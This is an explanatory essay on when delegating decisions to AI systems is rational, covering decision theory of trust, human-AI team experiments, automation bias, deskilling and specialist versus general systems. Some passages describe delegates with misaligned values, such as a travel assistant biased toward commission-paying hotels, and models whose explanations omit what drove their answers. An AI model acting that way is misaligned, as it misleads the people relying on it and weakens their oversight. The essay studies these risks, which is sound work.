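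Someone totally trusts a delegate if, on learning that the delegate expects any quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. If the delegate expects a house to sell for at least £300,000, for instance, then learning this makes her expect at least £300,000 too. The same must hold for every other quantity and every other threshold. In symbols, the condition is:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

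E(X) is the delegate's estimate of X, and E_π is the delegator's own.

The house also illustrates half of the proof. Suppose total trust fails because the owner, on learning that the delegate expects at least £300,000, would expect only £280,000. Now a buyer offers £290,000. Whenever the delegate expects £300,000 or more, it will reject the offer, which by her estimate loses £10,000 on average. She would do better to accept the offer herself, so she should not delegate this decision. Whenever total trust fails, a decision like this can be constructed. The other half of the proof shows that if total trust holds, no such decision exists.

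Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world, which can be pictured as a ring in either box A or box B. The delegator thinks each box equally likely. The delegate will be 80 per cent confident in A if the ring is in A, and 90 per cent confident in B if it is in B. A correct guess wins 1 and a wrong guess loses 1. The delegator expects to average 0 by guessing, but delegating yields 1 because the delegate always favours the correct box. She should also delegate every other decision about the ring, because the delegate is closer to the truth than she is in both states. Dorst and colleagues give the opposite case, an "anti-expert" that is always 80 per cent confident in the wrong box, so delegating to it yields −1.

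Most experts are worth deferring to on some decisions and not on others. Suppose half the mushrooms in a wood are edible, and an app always rates a mushroom as either 99 per cent or 1 per cent likely to be edible. Whichever rating it gives, it is right nine times in ten. If the task is to label photographs of the mushrooms, and a correct label earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, using the app yields an average of 0.8 points per photograph and guessing yields 0. But suppose the task is to decide which mushrooms to eat, and eating a poisonous one is 19 times as bad as eating an edible one is good. Someone who trusted the app would eat every mushroom it rated at 99 per cent. One in ten of those is poisonous, so the average result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19, or −1, per mushroom eaten. Eating none yields 0.

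The app fails total trust because someone who hears "99 per cent" should be only 90 per cent confident. It still does well on a common measure of accuracy, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and the app scores 0.098, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. Dorst and colleagues proved that someone totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity only if she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure, so doing better on one benchmark is not enough to deserve total trust. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this kind of result from single quantities to all of an expert's estimates at once.

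### Trust on one question

It makes sense to let the mushroom app label photographs, but not to let it make legal and financial decisions for its user. Most trust is limited in this way. Someone can trust an expert's estimates of certain quantities and ignore the expert's other estimates. *Local Trust*, an online explanation of the theory, gives the example of a national weather service, whose forecasts are a good guide to whether to take an umbrella but would be no guide to a company's share price in ten years.

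Delegating one kind of decision can be rational even when the delegator thinks the delegate's probabilities are badly wrong. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The delegator thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. The forecaster will say either 60 or 40 per cent, but the delegator considers the forecaster far too cautious. She will be certain that it will rain if the forecaster says 60, and certain that it won't if the forecaster says 40. The table shows her expected profit in pounds at several prices.

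| Price of the bet | She decides without the forecast | The forecaster decides | She hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30p | 20p | 20p | 35p |
| 45p | 5p | 27.5p | 27.5p |
| 50p | 0 | 25p | 25p |
| 90p | 0 | 0 | 5p |

At every price, letting the forecaster decide is at least as good as deciding without the forecast. Yet the forecaster and the delegator would disagree about some bets. At 90p the forecaster always refuses, because 60 per cent is too low to justify the price, whereas the delegator would buy after hearing "60 per cent". A person who had to delegate every decision could lose money because of such disagreements, but one who delegates only this bet cannot.

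The last column shows that hearing the forecast and then deciding is the best option. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for a similar general policy, in which people treat an AI system's output as one part of their total evidence. It claims that this would keep human experts practiced and give them more than an ethical reason to supervise the machine.

For an ideal reasoner, extra information never makes the expected result worse, so this policy does at least as well as delegation. But it requires a person to consider every case, and the table assumes that the delegator knows exactly how to correct the forecaster. The studies of managers and judges found that people who override a good formula often make its answers worse. An organisation with thousands of small cases to settle may do better to delegate them, so that its people can concentrate on decisions where they have information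 that the machine lacks.

### When values differ

So far the delegate has shared the delegator's goals, but many real delegates do not. A financial adviser, for example, wants her fee, though her clients may still be better off for hiring her. Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision to such a delegate is rational only if delegator and delegate are almost perfectly aligned. This means that a delegator who learned exactly what the delegate believes and values would agree with its preference between any two actions.

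The condition is strict because a single disagreement breaks it. If the delegate would rank any two actions the wrong way round, "every decision" includes one in which those two actions are the only options, and the delegate would choose the wrong one.

Whether a customer should delegate to a slightly biased travel assistant depends on how much its knowledge adds to her own. Suppose the assistant looks for a good hotel at a low price, but treats any hotel that pays it commission as if it were £10 better than it is. In an unfamiliar city, its knowledge of hotels would be worth £40 a booking to her if it had no bias. It will never pick a hotel that is more than £10 worse for her than the best one, so she gains at least £30 a booking by delegating. But if she is choosing between two hotels she already knows well, the assistant's knowledge adds nothing and its bias can only make the choice worse,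 so she should decide herself.

A larger bias can outweigh better information. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. The average is 2, so she would open it. Her delegate Bob will see one of the two values that are not in the box before he decides. If he shared her values, this would raise her average to 2.33, because he would leave the box closed after seeing the 8. But Bob has a bias that gives him an extra 4 for opening a box half the time and takes away 3 the other half. He therefore sometimes opens a box that he should leave closed and sometimes leaves closed one that he should open. This lowers Alice's average to 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding herself, so she should keep the decision.

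Economists had already studied delegation to people with different aims. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises work by Dessein, who found that delegating is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, and by Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal authority from real authority. A manager who signs every contract has formal authority. But if a program writes the shortlist and describes each option, it may have much of the real authority, because the manager never sees what it left out. Keeping the final say therefore protects against a biased delegate less than it appears to. These older models usually assume that the principal knows how the agent is biased, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that people can't assume this about an AI system.

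### Reach

A delegate may also have options the delegator lacks. A trading program can react to a price within a millisecond, and a system that reads forty languages can negotiate with suppliers its owner could not have contacted. Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect by giving Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values. Each meets one box at random, Alice from the first three and Bob from all five, and opens it if its average payoff is at least zero.

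| Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Decision | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave closed | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. She should delegate to him even though he is no better than she is at judging boxes, and she would still gain if he charged her a fee of 1 each time. It could even make sense to delegate to someone who wanted to harm her, if the worst of his options were better for her than the best of her own.

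Wider reach can also make delegation worse. If the two extra boxes were empty, Bob would waste time on them and average only 0.4. The larger danger is wide reach combined with poor judgement or different values. An assistant that drafts emails may embarrass its owner, and if it can also make payments, it may empty her bank account. A firm that connects a system to new tools therefore has to repeat the calculation, even if the system's accuracy and values haven't changed.

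A delegator can therefore make an imperfect system acceptable by improving its accuracy or values, or by restricting its reach or the kinds of decision it makes. Tomašev and colleagues include breaking a complex task into parts as a step in delegation. A shop owner might let a system reorder up to £500 of stock but choose new suppliers herself.

### What the calculations assume

Chow's rule depends on the cost of an error, but a rough figure is enough unless the decision is close. Reviewing one of the firm's unusual invoices reduces the chance of error from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, so a £50 review is worthwhile if an error costs more than £250, whether the true figure is £1,000 or £2,000. The firm shouldn't send ordinary invoices to the accountant, whatever an error costs, because she makes more mistakes on them than the program does.

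The results about total trust and differing values assume that both parties are ideal Bayesians, who have consistent probabilities, update them correctly on new evidence and always choose the option with the highest expected value. Neither people nor neural networks do this. Herrmann and colleagues accept that an AI system may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its preferences with the context. They argue that the theory is still a useful benchmark, and that if universal delegation to a transparent, rational delegate is hard to justify, it must be harder to justify with an opaque one.

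That is a reasonable argument for caution about universal delegation, but it gives less support to the claim that limited delegation to a misaligned system can be rational. The travel assistant is acceptable because its bias is stable and never costs more than £10. If a system's preferences changed with the wording of a request, a customer could not rely on that limit.

The theory also depends on the delegator's beliefs, which may be mistaken. Total trust describes how her opinions relate to the delegate's, but does not guarantee that the delegate is reliable. A person wrongly convinced that a fortune-teller is infallible would meet the definition, and according to the theorem she should delegate every decision to the fortune-teller.

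The chance of error on unfamiliar cases is the hardest figure to obtain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule gives the best result only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If the invoice program reported a 2 per cent chance of error on the unusual invoices when the true chance was 30 per cent, the rule would refer none of them and the firm would make all 48 errors.

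*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a machine to decline to answer. One is ambiguity, as when a handwritten digit might be a 1 or a 7. A program that has seen many such digits can learn how often each reading is right. The other is novelty, when the case is unlike anything in the training data. The program then has little basis for estimating its own chance of error, and separate checks for unfamiliar cases are unreliable too. Learning to defer has the same limitation, because it relies on past cases to predict when the expert will do better.

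Testing can help with the kinds of unusual cases the firm already knows about. If the program processes 59 invoices from new foreign suppliers without an error, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such invoices is below 5 per cent. If one invoice in ten comes from a new foreign supplier, the firm will need about 590 invoices to run this test. The test does not measure the program's error rate on types of invoice that first appear later.

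A delegator can also learn by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chose between deciding and delegating, and who gradually came to favour whichever had worked better. In their simple examples, the person usually settled on the right choice. This is a sensible way to find out whether a program can sort invoices, since a few early mistakes cost only a few thousand pounds. A hospital can't use it to find out whether a system should choose treatments, because early mistakes could kill patients. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

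## Whether people can tell when to rely on a machine

A machine's estimate of its own chance of error is least reliable on unfamiliar cases, so organisations often ask a person to watch for mistakes. The person adds common sense to the specialist machine's accuracy, as McCarthy expected doctors to do with MYCIN. This works only if the person can tell which of the machine's answers to accept.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, doubted that people can tell when to rely on a machine. He thought talk of superintelligent machines distracted from a nearer danger, "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He accepted delegation as long as people did not delude themselves about what machines understand and kept up their own skills. If a diagnostic program turned out to be better than human experts, he wrote, doctors would have a moral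 duty to use it.

He thinks delusion is hard to avoid because people assume that anything capable of an impressive feat must be an agent much like a human. He mentions Eliza, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It mostly turned the user's statements back into questions, yet some people confided in it as if it understood them.

Dennett offered no experiments, and he wrote before modern language models existed. These models have many of the abilities that their fluent answers suggest, so users who assume a model is competent will often be right. This makes his warning less true of these models in general, but it also gives users less practice at noticing when a model is not competent.

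### How people generalise from a machine's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

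For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. People did generalise between related subjects, such as chemistry and metabolism, and they reacted more to wrong answers than to right ones. Generalising in this way is sensible when judging a person, but it can fail with a model. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked which positions three footballers held after a series of swaps, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

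Because of such mistakes, a more capable model can give its users worse results. Suppose model A can answer only arithmetic questions. Model B can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but not on the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user has 100 questions on each of the three subjects. She realises that A can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. She assumes that B can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, she is better off with A.

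Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect, using a small language model trained on the survey to predict what people would expect. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but came last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. The eight scores under the second weighting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so that ranking is weak evidence against GPT-4. The survey also asked people to generalise from a single answer, and someone who has used a model for a year may know much better how it behaves.

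Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, find that people mistakenly expect machines to struggle with the same problems that people do. They gave ChatGPT 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for it than the rest. Participants nonetheless expected it to do worse on those problems. They also treated failure on an easy problem as strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability.

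In another experiment, participants chose either a person or ChatGPT to work on each of 60 problems. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard. After each choice, participants saw whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. The expected totals in the table are calculated from the success rates.

| Who does the problems | Success on easy problems | Success on hard problems | Expected successes out of 20 |
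|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of them | 78% | 23% | 10.1 |
| ChatGPT does all of them | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, ChatGPT the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 14.4 |

When the machine had a name and a human-like manner, 55 per cent of participants chose the best split and 34 per cent gave everything to ChatGPT. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box", 73 per cent chose the best split and 15 per cent gave it everything. So most people did learn from the results, and a less human presentation helped. Giving everything to ChatGPT also meant only 1.2 fewer successes in 20, a loss that is easy to miss.

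The same habit can make people reject a good system. Most answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, were very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some of its real mistakes. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is as useless as advice on baby food, but the baby-food answer seems stranger. Of the parents who saw strange mistakes, 39 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw equally useless but more understandable ones.

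*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect a machine's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Kandul et al. (2023) had people watch spacecraft landings in a computer game and guess which would succeed. They predicted an AI's landings less accurately than a human's, and underestimated the difference. People can also misjudge what a machine will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what the model chose.

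### The consultants who used GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group could spot a machine's limits in their own field. About half worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better work.

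The others had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen this problem because it was beyond GPT-4.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 scored about 19 percentage points lower on correctness than the group without it. The group that also received the introduction did no better than the group with GPT-4 alone. It scored 60 per cent against 71, though that difference could be due to chance. Coherence ratings rose as accuracy fell, so a manager who judged the reports by their coherence would have preferred those from the groups that were wrong more often.

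GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are little evidence of what current models can do. The researchers also deliberately chose a problem the model would get wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often consultants are misled in ordinary work. It remains useful because it showed that skilled people, working on familiar kinds of task, did not reliably notice which one the machine was bad at.

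Newer models can mislead managers in less obvious ways. Fortune (2026) describes a test of seven models, including GPT-5, in 15,000 simulations of business decisions, such as whether a company should aim for long-term or short-term growth. The models tended to recommend whatever was fashionable instead of responding to the company's situation. A manager who asks once will see a plausible argument for one option. To find out how much her company's situation affected the advice, she would have to describe a company in the opposite position and see whether the advice changed.

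### When a person and a machine do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The table breaks down the second comparison.

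| Experiments | Combination compared with its better member, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since few experiments tested them. The difference between the last two rows is better established, and two experiments with the same design help explain it. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in the other they identified birds. In both, they saw the AI's answer before making the final decision.

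A person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone only if they make different mistakes, and if whoever settles their disagreements picks the right answer more often than they would by always siding with the more accurate of the two. The accuracy figures in the first three rows below come from the experiments. The rest are estimates that assume the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated, and that the team never abandons an answer both had right or corrects one both had wrong.

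| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where exactly one of them is right | 48% | 36% |
| Of those, cases where the stronger member is right | 69% | 61% |
| Of those, cases the team gets right | 60% | 86% |

People overruled the AI's correct answers about the hotel reviews so often that they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They were good at telling when it was wrong about the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust a machine's answer. If so, human supervision is least effective on tasks where the machine most outperforms the person supervising it.

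Most of these experiments used older systems that sort cases into categories, a limit that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns about. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of Vaccaro and colleagues' work that will keep adding new studies, finds the same pattern in a larger body of research that includes generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results it covers could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never measured how well the AI did by itself. A firm that only compared its staff's performance with and without AI would see that they had improved, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

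Some teams of people and machines do succeed. In an experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a formula suggested how much stock to order, a language model revised the suggestion, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10 per cent higher than people with the formula or the model with the formula, whichever did better. The experiment covered only three simulated situations, but it shows that a person making the final decision can improve on a language model's suggestion.

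### Misjudging the evidence and oneself

Medical training does not guarantee that doctors will use a machine's advice well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists the predictions of an accurate AI system. As Dreyfuss and Raux summarise the result, the predictions did not make the diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight. They relied too heavily on their own judgement and treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

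Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having pneumonia. She then sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which should raise her estimate to 80 per cent. If the AI flags the same shadow and she counts the flag as a separate sign of equal strength, she will raise her estimate to 94 per cent, although she has learned nothing new.

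Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases were best given to either the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. AI support did help radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but that trial tested a way of dividing the work as well as the AI's advice.

People also have to know how good they are at the task. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had people and an AI system classify images. When the AI passed some images to people, the combination did better than the AI alone, even though the AI was better at the task than the people were. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they gained little. They were willing to use it and reasonably kept the images they thought they could classify, but they were poor at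 judging which ones they could.

Using a machine doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell when to rely on it. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which 246 Americans used AI on 20 logic problems and misjudged how well they had done. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple tasks. People who think a machine is saving them time have little reason to ask whether they should do the task themselves.

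### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without properly checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong answer, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. For example, a nurse who was reassured when Epic's first sepsis model gave no alert could have missed many patients with sepsis.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It adds that the problem is worst where people have many cases to get through. One reason is that checking an accurate program is unrewarding, and reviewers may stop looking carefully long before they find an error. If a program is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer has to work for more than eight hours, on average,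 to find one error. If the program is right 999 times in 1,000, that rises to more than eighty hours.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone will not give them more time or better information. According to *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that human oversight often becomes a formality, in which a person approves the answer without examining it.

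Even when warned that a machine is unsure, people may not be able to tell when to rely on it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model had answered 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing its two most likely answers made people much more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76. A referral system would send such low-confidence questions to a person, so showing the model's answers along with them may lose much of the benefit of referral.

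People can also trust machines too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. They found that people were less willing to rely on a formula after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The Michigan hospital that dropped Goldberg's formula because of its obvious errors may have made the same mistake. But other researchers have found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

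Dreyfuss and Raux offer a way to reconcile these findings. If people judge a machine as they would a person, a success at something hard will make them trust it too much, and a silly mistake will make them trust it too little. General advice to be more sceptical would then reduce the first error but increase the second. People need to know which answers to doubt, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that the usual aids, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average.

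### Loss of skill

Dennett's other condition was that people keep their skills, which he summed up as "Use it or lose it." The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued this in more detail in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But someone who rarely does the job gets worse at it, and failures tend to happen in unusual conditions that call for more skill than normal.

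Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually spent years running it by hand. They could draw on that experience, but their successors would never acquire it. A system can therefore appear well supervised for a decade and become less safe as its original operators retire, even if the machine doesn't change.

A 2025 study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, gives some evidence of such a decline. Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel, and examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the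 three months afterwards.

Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of six percentage points in groups of this size. But the study compared results before and after a change, without randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the AI was responsible, doctors who had grown used to its help may have paid less attention when they worked without it, without losing any skill. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The doctors were all experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees who learn with AI from the start.

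### Supervision that the evidence supports

Laws and company policies often favour having a person approve each decision, because this seems to give people the most control. The experiments support this approach mainly when the person is better at the task than the machine, as with the birds, or knows something the machine doesn't.

Where the machine is stronger, the evidence favours dividing the work in advance. Cases should be assigned to the machine or to a person according to measured error rates, because people are poor at making that choice intuitively. The machine can also refer cases to a person, as in the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, provided that someone has tested how well it identifies the cases it finds difficult. Direct evidence for a fixed division is still limited. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected had assigned separate parts of a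 task to people and machines beforehand, and the average gain in those three could easily be due to chance.

When a person and a machine both have to consider the same case, it is safer for the person to reach a view before seeing the machine's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the same pattern of help only when the model was right did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A hospital could have a doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and send any disagreement to a colleague. This takes longer than approving the machine's answer, so it makes most sense for serious or irreversible decisions.

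*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise AI systems during long autonomous tasks, because reviewing only the finished output does not reliably reveal errors. A program may also have already deleted the wrong files before a reviewer sees its final report. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that AI systems make mistakes unlike those of people, which human reviewers may struggle to recognise.

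Some experimental evidence supports having people check a machine's work while it is in progress. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a system in which language models carried out social-science research but needed a person's approval at certain stages. Human review caught some errors earlier and kept others from going further. It helped most with a set of historical records that few publications discuss, where the models had the least to draw on. However, a substantial share of the projects still failed to make a credible case about cause and effect.

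Organisations can also test their supervisors. Airports do this with baggage scanners, where software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A bank could put known errors among the loan decisions its staff review. If the staff catch only three in ten, the bank learns their approval offers little protection, however carefully they seem to work.

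Because of Bainbridge's problem, people need regular practice without the machine. If doctors did some colonoscopies without AI, a hospital could notice a falling detection rate in time to retrain them. The patients in those procedures would lose any benefit the AI provides, so the hospital would have to decide how much of that benefit to give up to maintain its doctors' unaided skills.

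## One general system or many specialist ones

A hospital that wants help with reading scans, drafting letters and checking prescriptions could buy three specialist systems or use one general model for all three tasks. The choice affects how accurate the software is and how well anyone can check it before relying on it. People who test or supervise a system need to know what it should be doing, and this is easier with a specialist because its makers had to define its task before they could build it.

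### The verification argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a general system needs a different kind of check from a specialist one. One of their examples is a toaster, whose designer imagines how the heating element will affect a slice of bread. If someone puts a cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire, because the designer had only bread in mind. Engineers who build a nuclear reactor imagine many more situations, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and design the reactor so that none of them leads to a catastrophe. An inspector can then go through the same situations.

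Deep Blue's programmers could not list a good move for every chess position, because there are too many positions. If they had written in their own choices, the machine would have played no better than they did. To build a machine that could beat Kasparov, they had to give up predicting its individual moves. But they could still reasonably expect those moves to lead to a win, which the rules of chess define exactly.

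A general system will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users foresaw, so nobody can list the right behaviour for each one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that its designers would have to specify safe behaviour by its consequences, for example by requiring that the system's actions do not harm people. To follow that requirement, the system must predict what its actions will lead to. Nobody can test its behaviour in every setting, so an inspector would have to verify what it is trying to do. They compare the designers' position to that of an engineer who does not know whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe.

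Specialist systems are harder to check than the reactor example suggests. KataGo's developers could not test every position in Go, and attackers found some that it played so badly that it lost. But everyone agreed that losing was a failure, so the developers knew what to fix. A specialist's main advantage is that testers can recognise its mistakes, even if they can't find all of them in advance.

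### How well the argument fits current models

People constantly give language models tasks that no developer listed, and often nobody has defined a correct answer. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, point out that a model's answer can mislead even when every statement in it is true. For instance, a summary of a witness statement might leave out the one sentence that supports the suspect's alibi, and a tester with a list of facts to check would still pass it.

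Current models fit the rest of the argument less well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind a system that chooses actions by their distant consequences, as Deep Blue chose moves by searching ahead. A model can translate a letter without doing this. Its developers shaped its behaviour through training rather than writing a goal into it, so it may have no single goal. Agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, come much closer to the description.

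Bostrom and Yudkowsky were right about the difficulty, but even for agents, nobody has a dependable way to carry out the check they wanted. Asking the model is unreliable. Relins and Birks cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models' explanations of their reasoning often leave out what determined the answer. Some researchers study models' internal workings directly, but their methods are not ready for routine use, and a police force that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot see the model's internal workings. In practice, developers mostly test behaviour on as many cases as they can.

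A delegator can avoid much of the problem by using a general model for only one task. If a parcel company uses one to sort complaints into five categories, its staff can label 500 complaints by hand and measure how often the model agrees with them. The company does not need to check how the model would behave as a tutor or a programmer, as long as the model can only choose a category. The problem is greatest when people give a model open-ended work or the means to act.

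### The case for specialists

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks. By this definition, a system that only recommends videos is a specialist even if it has trillions of parameters.

They first consider objections to specialisation. They see no reason to worry that it will harm software as it harmed assembly-line workers, whose narrow, repetitive jobs bored them and damaged their health. A more serious objection is Stein's paradox, a statistical result showing that someone who has to estimate three or more quantities can lower the total expected error by estimating them together, even if the quantities are unrelated. Suppose a darts club judges ten new players by their scores on one evening. The highest scores are probably partly due to good luck and the lowest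 to bad luck, so the club should move all ten estimates somewhat closer to the average.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that learning from everything at once takes more computing power and makes it easier for private or malicious data to get in. A simpler reply is that Stein's result is about total error, and the club's method will tend to underrate a player who really is exceptional. Someone who only needs to judge that player may do better by ignoring the other nine, just as a hospital with unusual patients may do better with a model trained only on patients like them.

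Advocates of specialist models argue for them mainly on grounds of security and engineering. General models learn from huge collections of web pages, which are so varied that harmful material is difficult to spot. Unwanted material is easier to spot in a narrow collection, such as a set of chest X-rays, where a recipe would stand out. Engineers also prefer to build complicated systems from parts that each do one job, because they can test each part separately. For example, the function SHA-256 only turns files into short fingerprints, so cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly, and it is now part of almost all complex software. Engineers can also restrict each part to the access it needs. A model that only answers questions doesn't need the webcam or the file system, and withholding that access limits the damage a fault or an intruder can do.

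Some of these benefits come more from careful engineering than from narrow ability, since a company can also restrict a general model's access. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also accept that specialisation can go too far, because a tool that fits one setting perfectly may stop working when the setting changes. They compare such tools to deer whose antlers are too heavy for them. For some tasks, such as translating a letter or moderating hate speech, no one can write a complete specification, so they suggest specifying who may set and change the rules.

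Specialist systems could also provide breadth collectively. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing range of services that each perform some task, instead of a single machine with a mind and goals of its own. Together, these services could eventually automate nearly all human work. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, and explained in a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. The services would offer agents too, but no single agent would need to be in charge of everything.

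This would suit cautious delegators, who could give each service a limited job and limited access. But some customers want an agent with wide abilities and little supervision, which they can tell to "run my online shop and make money", and companies have a strong incentive to sell one. Drexler reviewed his proposal four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and thought it fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. One important difference is that many apparently separate AI services now run on the same few general models, so they may share the same faults.

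Relins and Birks propose that governance should follow "the model, not the wrapper". They would treat a tool sold to police for summarising interviews as a general system if it sends each interview to a general model, however narrow the tool looks. They also recommend that police use a narrow tool whenever one could do the job and the necessary data, methods and expertise are available. They say a force that chooses a general model should record why no narrow tool was suitable.

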